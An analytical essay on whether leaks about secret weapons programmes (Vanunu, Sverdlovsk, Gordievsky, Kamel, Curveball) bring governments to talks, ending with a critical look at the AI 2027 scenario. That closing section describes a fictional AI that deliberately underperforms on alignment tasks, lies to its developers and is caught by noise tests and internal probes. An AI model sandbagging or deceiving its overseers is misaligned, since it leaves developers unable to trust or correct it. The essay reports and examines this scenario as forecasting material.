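Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. He worked in Machon 2, an underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and made bomb parts. In November 1985 the centre laid him off with 180 others to save money. Security officers had also grown uneasy about his political contacts with Arab students at his university. According to a hostile account by Gerald Steinberg, an Israeli political scientist, for the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2004), Vanunu travelled to Australia and converted to Christianity, and church officials there put him in touch with journalists.

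Peter Hounam, a reporter on the London Sunday Times, flew to Australia to meet Vanunu, who had smuggled a camera into Machon 2 and taken more than 60 photographs. Vanunu could also quote the rates at which material flowed through the plant. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986), published on 5 October, used this evidence to describe a factory that made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The reactor had a nominal power of 26 megawatts, but the newspaper thought it was probably running at about 150, with a cooling system that disguised the output. In the previous six years Israel had added equipment for making parts of thermonuclear weapons, which can destroy whole cities.

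Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that a mistake would have had severe consequences for his career, the newspaper and its editor. His team questioned Vanunu for four weeks. They asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to interview him and look for scientific flaws. Barnaby found none, and said the flow rates matched the quantities of plutonium. Theodore Taylor, who had worked on early American bomb designs, studied the photographs and a transcript. He concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least a decade, with a programme considerably more advanced than any earlier report had suggested. Other scientists in Britain's nuclear industry agreed, but asked not to be named.

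These checks tested whether Vanunu was describing a real plutonium plant that he knew from the inside. They could not establish how long the plant had run at the rate he gave, and nobody had counted any weapons. The paper calculated its estimate of 100 to 200 weapons, which is consistent with ten bombs a year for ten to twenty years. It called this ten times the previous estimate but did not say whose estimate that was.

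Lower estimates of Israel's arsenal have held up better. In his chapter *Israel* (2008), Avner Cohen, the leading historian of the programme, writes that after Vanunu it became common to credit Israel with 100 to 200 weapons. The American journalist Seymour Hersh later claimed 300 or more, but newer estimates, which Cohen says rest on leaks attributed to American intelligence, put the arsenal at around 100 or even fewer.

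### Rome and a closed trial

Vanunu grew impatient while the paper checked his story, and approached a rival, the Sunday Mirror. Amnesty International UK repeats an allegation that the Mirror's owner, Robert Maxwell, told Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, that Vanunu was in London. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* says the agents sent to find him were ordered not to do anything in London that might harm relations between Margaret Thatcher and Shimon Peres, the Israeli prime minister. So an agent who called herself Cindy befriended him and suggested a holiday in Italy. They flew to Rome on 30 September, where Israeli agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. The article appeared on 5 October.

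An Israeli court tried Vanunu behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, as Segula's *October 5 1986* recounts. By December 1986, Italy was trying to find out whether Israel had violated its sovereignty by kidnapping him, and Israel promised "clarifications", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

### What the Americans already knew

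Israel began building Dimona in 1958 with French help, and American intelligence identified the site in 1960. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes a recently declassified intelligence report from December 1960 that listed a plutonium separation plant as part of the project. But later American estimates described such a plant as something Israel had not yet decided on.

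American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Before each visit, the staff spent weeks preparing to mislead them about the reactor and its purpose. Israel finished the underground separation plant by 1965 and started producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. A few weeks before the war of June 1967, visiting Americans reported that Dimona had no separation plant. Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices just before that war.

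By 1969 the deception was becoming less convincing. Officials still disagreed about whether Israel had a finished weapon, but the State Department advised President Nixon that it "might very well" have one. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a 1976 poll in which 62 per cent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb. In 1982 the French journalist Pierre Péan published evidence that the reactor's cooling circuits were two to three times larger than its stated power required.

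Washington therefore already knew about the Israeli bomb before Vanunu spoke, and he confirmed what much of the public believed. He added details of the programme's size and maturity, and pictures of the hidden plant. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, a 1987 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged his revelations "not entirely new", but noted that, unlike earlier information, they came from an identifiable source.

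### The understanding of 1969

Israel answered the story with a sentence it had used since the 1960s. According to JTA's *Peres* (1986), Peres told his cabinet on the day of publication that Israel would "not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area", and the Foreign Ministry issued the same words. This was Israel's policy of deliberate ambiguity in practice, which Israelis call *amimut* and Cohen prefers to call opacity.

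The formula depends on the meaning of "introduce". In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an American assistant secretary of defence, was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighters with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically having them. Rabin argued that it did so only if it tested them and declared them publicly. Years later Warnke told Cohen he had realised at that moment that Israel already had the bomb.

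Nixon took office two months later. In *Israel crosses the threshold*, Cohen and Burr (2006) use declassified papers to reconstruct the secret debate that followed. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to stop the programme. A committee under Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, proposed asking Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promise not to possess nuclear weapons. Some members were ready to threaten to withhold the Phantoms, but Nixon did not want to use the aircraft as leverage. When two senior officials put the questions to Rabin on 29 July 1969, they had nothing to threaten him with, and he gave no answers.

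On 26 September Nixon met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, alone in the Oval Office. No record of the conversation has surfaced. According to Kissinger's later memoranda, Nixon told her his main concern was that Israel not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or conduct nuclear tests. Cohen and Burr infer that she admitted in some form that Israel had the capability. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), which published the papers, sums up her side of the bargain as no test, no declaration and no visibility. In return the White House stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty, and the American visits to Dimona ended.

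The understanding let Nixon avoid a public quarrel with Israel and its American supporters. The government also feared being blamed for an Israeli bomb. When a congressman asked in 1975 what the government knew, State Department officials answered evasively. They worried that a franker statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among America's allies that years of rumour had not.

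### Why nobody demanded talks

Vanunu broke the secrecy around Israel's bomb without breaching the 1969 understanding, because Israel itself had still not tested, declared or displayed a weapon. The government kidnapped him and refused to comment on his evidence. Washington could go on treating the bomb as unconfirmed, though US intelligence had been convinced for more than a decade that it existed.

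Pressure from the United States was the most likely route to talks, but the United States did not apply it. Cohen writes that Washington protected Israel whenever its nuclear programme came under attack at the United Nations or the IAEA, and that this influenced other Western governments. Cohen and Burr found that no president since Nixon had acknowledged the Israeli bomb or pressed Israel to join the treaty. Washington had a means of pressure in 1969 but chose not to use it, and by 1986 it had tolerated the result for 17 years.

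Israel had broken no treaty it had joined, so other governments could make only political complaints. Cohen found that even the official Arab response was "relatively mute and restrained". He does not explain why. Arab governments may have held back because they could not have taken the bomb away, and a loud protest would have led their citizens to ask what they planned to do about it.

The Israeli public did not press for a debate either. Cohen describes overwhelming support for the policy. Military censors still required Israeli journalists to attribute any statement about their country's nuclear weapons to "foreign sources", and the Sunday Times had now given them a detailed one to cite.

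### Norway's heavy water

Norway was the exception. It had secretly sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the Dimona reactor in 1959 and shipped one more ton in 1970. Israel had promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes and to allow inspections. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI had revealed the sale in 1979, but Norway had not inspected the water since 1961.

On 10 November 1986, five weeks after the Sunday Times article, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a small American research group, published a study revealing Norway's right to inspect. Gary Milhollin, the group's director, timed it to follow Vanunu's disclosure. His account, the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, says the Norwegian Foreign Ministry flatly rejected the findings. On 6 February 1987 Norwegian state radio broadcast a documentary in which Milhollin and Barnaby,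 the physicist who had questioned Vanunu, urged Norway to use its rights. A week later the government said it would ask Israel to admit the IAEA.

In April Peres, by then foreign minister, gave Israel's refusal to Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, at a conference in Rome, according to JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the Iaea the Use It* (1987). Israel argued that it could not tell Norwegian heavy water from other stocks and that the IAEA was biased. But the two governments kept talking, and the Los Angeles Times' *Norway to Query Israel on Possible Atomic Diversion* reported that their officials had met several times. It also quoted a Norwegian spokesman who said the sales contract gave his country the right to inspect.

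In 1988 Israel offered to show Norwegian inspectors about nine tons of heavy water somewhere other than Dimona, without guaranteeing that the water was Norwegian. Negotiators initialled this compromise in June, but it collapsed after Kåre Willoch, who chaired the Norwegian parliament's foreign relations committee, announced on television that he could not support it. The dispute ended in April 1990, when Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tons rather than allow an inspection. Israel said it had lost the rest in operation. Milhollin calculated that it had kept about eight tons more. Israel never had to account for the plutonium it had made with the water, and the buy-back ended Norway's right to inspect, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*.

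Milhollin claimed that this was the first time anyone had forced Israel to do something significant in its nuclear programme. But President Kennedy had made Israel accept regular American visits to Dimona in 1963, and Milhollin was describing his own campaign. Still, his sequence of events is consistent with the news reports, and Cohen also treats Norway as the only Western country where Vanunu's revelations became a political issue.

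Vanunu's story was only one cause of the Norwegian talks. It made the old sale embarrassing and allowed Barnaby to tell Norwegians how Israel was using their heavy water. The inspection clause gave Oslo something specific to demand, and opposition politicians stopped the government from accepting a weak settlement. The United States had supplied four tons of heavy water under a similar promise, but American officials said they were satisfied with how Israel was keeping it and that Norway had not officially asked for their help.

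### Did he matter later?

Vanunu's disclosure might have had a delayed effect by strengthening Arab demands that Israel give up its weapons, though those demands predated it. Iran and Egypt proposed a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1974. Israel endorsed the idea in 1980, on condition that negotiations begin only after every state in the region had recognised Israel and made peace with it. According to Cohen, the proposal allowed Israel to support non-proliferation in principle while staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeping its own programme unacknowledged.

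In 1992 Israel and several Arab states began regional arms control talks. The talks were part of the peace process that began with the Madrid conference after the 1991 Gulf War, which explains their timing. Egypt wanted Israel's nuclear programme on the agenda and Israel in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel wanted to build confidence first and leave the nuclear question until there was peace, and the talks broke down over this in 1995. Vanunu's evidence may have made Israel's silence harder to defend, but Egypt had been making its demand since before he started work at Dimona. Crediting him with a part in the talks would require an Egyptian negotiator or document that cited his evidence.

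Also in 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. To win Arab consent, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution that called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and for every state in the region to join the treaty. The resolution did not name Israel, and its complaint about nuclear facilities without safeguards did not depend on Vanunu's disclosures, since it was common knowledge that IAEA inspectors could not enter Dimona.

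Steinberg does connect Vanunu with this kind of pressure. He writes that Egypt led a growing campaign against Israeli ambiguity at the United Nations and at the treaty's review conferences, especially under Amr Moussa, its foreign minister from 1991 to 2001. He calls the campaign in support of Vanunu an important instrument in a wider "political war against Israel". On this account Vanunu was useful to people who already opposed the Israeli bomb, but that doesn't show he started the diplomacy. Steinberg was writing to discredit Vanunu's supporters, so he had reason to tie them to Israel's adversaries.

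The treaty's members agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never met. Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, which set up a separate series of conferences that grew out of the 1995 promise. The first met in November 2019, 33 years after the Sunday Times article, and Israel and the United States stayed away. Cohen and Burr argued in 2006 that a nuclear-free Middle East could not be discussed properly until Israel and the rest of the world openly acknowledged Israel's nuclear status. Vanunu's evidence could not substitute for acknowledgement by the Israeli government.

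### Damage to the secret, or help to the deterrent

Steinberg believed that Vanunu had harmed Israel, because ambiguity works by keeping attention off the details and the photographs drew attention to the size and type of the arsenal. He also thought that Vanunu gave away few real secrets and, as a low-level technician, had no access to some of the things he described. He thought the kidnapping made matters worse because it convinced people that the story was true. Israel might have done better to ignore and ridicule Vanunu.

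Steinberg mentions, without endorsing it, a theory that Vanunu was a Mossad agent whose story was meant to make Israel's deterrent more credible. Nothing in the case supports this theory, and it would mean that Vanunu served a long prison sentence as part of the plot. But his disclosures could have strengthened the deterrent without any plot. A weapon deters only enemies who believe it exists, and Vanunu gave them better reason to believe this without the Israeli government making a threat or an admission.

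The article probably added little to Israel's deterrence, because Arab leaders already took the bomb seriously. Cohen finds hints of this in comments Egyptian President Anwar Sadat made on his visit to Jerusalem in 1977, nine years before the article. Israeli writers credit the bomb with deterring Iraq from putting chemical warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel in 1991, but Iraq also faced American threats.

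The revelations also did Israel little diplomatic harm. Cohen says they briefly seemed to end the secrecy, until it became clear that other governments did not want to look further into the programme. Israel kept expanding it. After the 1991 war it ordered three submarines from Germany, which Cohen presumes gave it nuclear weapons at sea. The Israeli government has not confirmed that either.

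## Other revelations that test the pattern: Sverdlovsk, Gordievsky, Kamel and Curveball

Vanunu smuggled photographs out of Dimona, and the scientists who examined his evidence found no flaws in it. The first people to report a germ accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had only rumours, which Moscow denied for twelve years. Sverdlovsk and three later cases show that a revelation's effect depends heavily on whether anyone can check it and on what the government that hears it already wants to do.

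### Sverdlovsk: a denial nobody could check

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés printed a short report of a major germ accident in Russia. It put the deaths in the thousands but gave no details. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, traces what followed. That month the CIA was weighing an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but its analysts thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons store. Early in 1980 the Frankfurt paper added that an explosion at a secret military installation in April 1979 had released anthrax spores, and major British and West German newspapers picked up the story.

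American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. Washington had held this material for months without seeing what it meant. The émigrés gave the analysts a place and a date to search for.

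By March 1980 most American agencies attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military site and saw a "high probability" that a weapons programme was still active there, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing weapons.

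On 17 March the American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow, because Washington wanted to act before the BWC's first review conference ended in Geneva. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), Viktor Komplektov, head of the Soviet foreign ministry's American department, replied three days later that people had fallen ill after eating meat from infected cattle, which traders had sold without proper veterinary checks, and that the outbreak therefore had nothing to do with the convention. He also complained that everything the ambassador had said on the 17th had appeared in the press within 24 hours. Moscow denied the accusation even though it had become public almost at once, just as it denied the one made in secret in 1990 over Pasechnik's evidence.

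The meat story was believable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and people can catch it from infected meat. A State Department spokesman at first called the explanation "plausible" (Time, *Infected meat or a weapon?*), but senior officials then said they were not satisfied. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that by the end of the month the Carter administration had decided to reject it outright. Washington proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists. Britain was more cautious. In April Douglas Hurd, then a junior minister, told parliament that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" (Hansard, 1980).

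Autopsies could have settled the question, because inhaled anthrax attacks the chest and swallowed anthrax attacks the gut. But the Soviets held the autopsy evidence, and Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. American analysts thought that both forms had occurred. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, so they supposed that some later victims had eaten meat from cattle the cloud had infected.

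Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing campaigner against germ weapons, examined the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. He doubted the sources, most of whom were passing on what Soviet doctors had said, because the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped investigate Washington's charge that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence had not supported it. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened his doubts about the same agencies' claims over Sverdlovsk.

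In April 1988 three senior Soviet health officials presented the meat story, with autopsy data, at meetings Meselson had arranged in the United States. The written report Moscow had given the American government was two and a half pages long, according to a State Department cable (1988). Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

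Russians themselves discredited the story. Journalists attacked it in 1990, and in February 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief during the outbreak, privately told President Bush that the Americans had been right. Meselson's team visited the city that June and saw tissue slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. On a second visit in 1993, the team mapped the locations of nearly all the victims.

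Meselson and his colleagues published the results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city, livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so infected meat was no longer needed to explain why the outbreak lasted so long. Specialists still disagreed about how much anthrax had been released. Meselson estimated a few milligrams to a gram, which would be consistent with lawful defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds.

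The émigré reports were right about the main point and wrong about much else. The accident happened because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent, not because of an explosion. Rumours nearly always contain such mistakes, and nobody could identify them without access to the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the Soviet figures of 96 cases and 66 deaths, although witnesses spoke of about 105 dead and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Even in 1998 a Russian general denied the accident and claimed that his own computer analysis favoured sabotage.

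### Gordievsky: news of a rival's fear

Oleg Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain until he fled the Soviet Union in 1985. His most famous report was about Soviet fear of a Western attack. In the early 1980s the KGB set up a project called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. The signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, the removal of treasures from museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

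In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that on the 8th or 9th Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe, and that the KGB feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The British passed some of his reporting to Washington.

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but in January 1984 he gave a speech calling for dialogue with it. E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* makes the strongest claim about Gordievsky's influence on this change. It argues that his information about the exercise, which Thatcher pressed on Reagan, convinced the president and changed the course of international relations. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum*, by the agency's historian Benjamin Fischer, says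 more modestly that Thatcher tried to use the war scare to influence Reagan's thinking.

Some of Reagan's writings support the claim. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. In his memoirs he recalled that he had realised that autumn how many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. Neither passage mentions Able Archer or a British source.

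The best evidence against it comes from Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time. The *Editorial Note* on the war scare in the State Department's official history of Reagan's foreign policy prints a record of what he told an intelligence official in December 1988. McFarlane remembered the reporting later linked to Gordievsky and had discussed it with Reagan several times. Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which he could not let bother him, or faking fear to intimidate him, which was an even better reason to ignore them. He had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and the January speech was part of that plan.

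McFarlane heard these conversations, but he also had a reason to present the change as a strategy rather than a reaction to a fright. His account and the diary can both be true if Reagan was already moving towards talks when he was struck by the Soviets' fear. Gordievsky's reports would then have reinforced a decision Reagan had largely made.

The American intelligence agencies can hardly have persuaded Reagan that the Soviet fears were genuine, because in May 1984, four months after the speech, they told him that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of war. William Casey, the CIA director, was less sure. According to the National Security Archive, he warned Reagan that the Soviet military measures were expensive, which made the professed fears look more genuine.

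Historians also dispute whether Moscow was as frightened as Gordievsky said. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc and finds little sign of panic. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German allies that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and the project did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and did not discuss a possible attack. The Soviet side ended its extra alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, which a fearful government would hardly have done.

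The main evidence on the other side is American. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew during the exercise that Soviet commanders in East Germany had ordered armed fighter-bombers to stand ready at 30 minutes' notice. A report that reached him weeks later described "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the intelligence agencies had given too little weight to the possibility that the scare was real.

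Miles has the better evidence about the top leadership, since American records cannot show what the Politburo thought. But the KGB's central archives remain closed, and several of his Soviet witnesses had reason to belittle a man they regarded as a traitor. His findings are stronger evidence against the story that the world nearly went to war than against the idea that some Soviet officers were worried.

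The effect on Reagan depended less on whether the Soviet fear was justified than on whether he believed it was real. Washington learned from Gordievsky's information how it looked to Moscow, and could change its own tone without waiting for Moscow to admit anything. This way of encouraging talks differs from exposing a secret weapon, and in this case the evidence supports a modest effect.

Gordievsky gave a much fuller account after he fled. American officials received it in October 1985, a month before Reagan first met Gorbachev in Geneva. The two governments had announced that meeting in July, so his account cannot have caused it.

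### Hussein Kamel: a defector and a team of inspectors

Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were both Saddam's daughters. By then, UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for more than four years. After the Gulf War, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles under the supervision of a new body, UNSCOM, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions were to stay until Iraq complied.

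Politicians later credited Kamel with exposing Iraq's biological weapons, but the inspectors had uncovered much of the programme before he left. Iraq at first denied having one, then admitted only to research. UNSCOM traced its purchases of tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel's flight, it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk but denied putting either into a weapon.

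Within two weeks of Kamel's departure, Iraq had dropped that denial and admitted filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It named further agents and production sites, and revealed a crash effort in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. On 20 August, officials directed Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. Boxes there held more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme. The officials blamed Kamel for hiding everything.

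Ekéus did not interview Kamel until 22 August, in Amman, so Iraq had made its main admissions before the inspectors heard from him. It confessed because it expected him to talk and wanted its own account, which blamed him, to come out first.

The threat worked because UNSCOM was already in place to use Kamel's information. It had a list of unanswered questions, knew the buildings, could demand access to more of them, and reported to the Security Council, which controlled the sanctions. The visitors who followed up Pasechnik's account had no such means of punishing evasion. Without UNSCOM's work on the growth medium, Iraq might have been able to deny everything Kamel said, as it had with earlier accusers.

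Kamel also told Ekéus that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. The record of the interview stayed confidential until the press obtained it early in 2003. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney cited Kamel among the defectors whose testimony showed that Saddam had resumed his pursuit of nuclear weapons, although Kamel had left Iraq seven years earlier. Saddam's supporters had killed him within days of his return in February 1996. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. American officials had used Kamel's account of the concealment, which suited them, and left out his account of the destruction.

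### Curveball: a false story and a war

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped build germ-weapons laboratories on lorries, and that he had seen an accident at one kill 12 people. The Germans passed about 100 reports of his statements to the American Defense Intelligence Agency under the code name Curveball, but would not let the Americans question him freely.

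Curveball's story fitted what Western governments expected. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995, and mobile laboratories would explain why inspectors could find nothing more. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had mobile plants for making germ weapons. The commission that President George W. Bush appointed to study the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that this judgement had rested almost entirely on Curveball. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, and they and their superiors later disagreed about how far up the warnings had gone.

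On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the story to the UN Security Council, with drawings of the lorries. Within days of his speech, UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous November, visited the site that Curveball had described and found no sign of a germ laboratory. The invasion began on 20 March. Investigators who went to Iraq afterwards established that Curveball had lost his job at the site in 1995 and could not have seen the accident. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

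The inspectors had made Kamel's defection productive, but they could not stop Curveball's story from doing harm. His false report about lorries was hard to disprove, because the lorries could always be somewhere else. More important, Washington was no longer waiting for the inspectors' findings.

The caution about talks that follow a revelation also applies to a war. Bush's government was preparing to invade before Powell spoke, and it had other arguments, including Iraq's supposed nuclear purchases and its defiance of the Security Council. It would very probably have gone to war without Curveball, but his story gave the public case its most vivid evidence and made the danger sound immediate. Kamel's and Curveball's accounts both reached governments that were hostile to Iraq, and those governments' readiness to bargain or fight affected the result much more than the quality of the information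 did.

### The revelations nobody remembers

All four cases are well known, as are Pasechnik, Natanz and Vanunu, but most reports from insiders and exiles are not. Wampler and Blanton's papers contain several forgotten ones. In 1980 two dentists repeated what doctors they knew had told them about deaths in Sverdlovsk. In 1982 a resident described an accident at a "special factory", and another source attributed the trouble to a chemical plant. Officials filed these reports and nothing followed. If the Soviet Union had survived and kept its archives and cities closed, historians might still consider the Sverdlovsk allegations unproven.

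An invented example shows how this can mislead people who study the record. Suppose insiders reveal 50 secret programmes, and talks follow in five cases. Historians write about all five, but about only three dramatic failures out of the other 45. A reader who counts the published cases finds that talks followed in five of eight, or more than 60 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers because there is no list of the failures.

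Retelling can also exaggerate a single case. Miles found that most of the evidence for a near war in 1983 came from four published versions of Gordievsky's recollections, which later authors cited through one another. Torigian's review of Miles (2021, *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*) opens with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations. People repeat the story of a spy who averted a war because it has the same appeal.

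Secrecy hides some successes too, since a warning that led a government to change its policy may still be classified. But governments and intelligence services have an interest in eventually publicising their successes, as the many memoirs and authorised histories of defectors suggest. Nobody has a similar interest in publicising a true report that officials read and ignored. The forgotten cases are therefore more likely to be failures, and the share of famous revelations that led to talks is probably much higher than the chance that the next revelation will do so.

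## What AI scenarios say a leaked laboratory document would do

The claim that a leaked laboratory document could bring a rival government to talks comes largely from scenario forecasting, in which forecasters write a detailed story about one possible future and ask at each step what would plausibly happen next. Armed forces do something similar when they simulate a war over Taiwan. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five such stories so that policymakers can test their plans against different futures. A good scenario can draw attention to a step planners had overlooked. But the writers invent the events, so a fictional leak that leads to talks is much weaker evidence than a real leak that didn't.

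The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at every mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text in a livelier style. According to the online edition (AI Futures Project, 2025), the five authors drafted the story period by period, then scrapped it and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median forecasts were later. They also warn that the story becomes much less certain after 2026, and the leak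 comes after that, in October 2027.

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American laboratory, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival, into which the Chinese government gradually merges the country's best researchers. In the scenario, by August 2027 American companies control 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and China has 10 per cent.

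### A memo reaches the New York Times

In September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of subjects the trainers could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest.

When OpenBrain's researchers add random disturbance, or "noise", to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a system worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes that read the system's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover while it does unrelated work. Either finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they worry the researchers, who circulate an internal memo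 explaining why they are concerned.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor. OpenBrain's executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario says more plainly that the researchers discover the AI has lied to them about its work, but still calls the evidence "speculative but frightening".

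In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The headline reads "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also reports that in tests the system was extremely capable of helping to make biological weapons, persuading people and doing most office jobs. Americans already distrust AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help inflame the reaction. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem.

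Allied governments are furious to learn that Washington has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work). They hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after the staff protest. The worried researchers then ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 inside the company.

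Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated "an eleventh-hour treaty". Both options "seem extreme and unlikely". That phrase comes from the summary of the case for carrying on, so it may reflect the opponents' opinion more than the scenario's. Still, nobody in this debate argues for a treaty, and the story does not return to the summits.

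### What Beijing already knew

In the scenario, the American public learns much more from the leaked article than the Chinese government does, because Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, an earlier model, by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. In August the Americans use wiretaps to catch the last spy, but by then China has learned the design and abilities of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

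The memo itself could still give Beijing one new and important fact, that the leading American system may be working against its makers. OpenBrain's researchers write the memo in September, after China has lost its last source, so the spy could not have reported their evidence of misalignment. AI 2027 does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the scenario's dates.

In the scenario, China wants talks before the memo leaks. In August, two months earlier, it "has a natural interest in an arms control treaty" because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". The Americans have also thought about a treaty, and their diplomats ask whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. The memo later provides something close to such evidence. But in August, American officials prefer to increase their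 country's lead.

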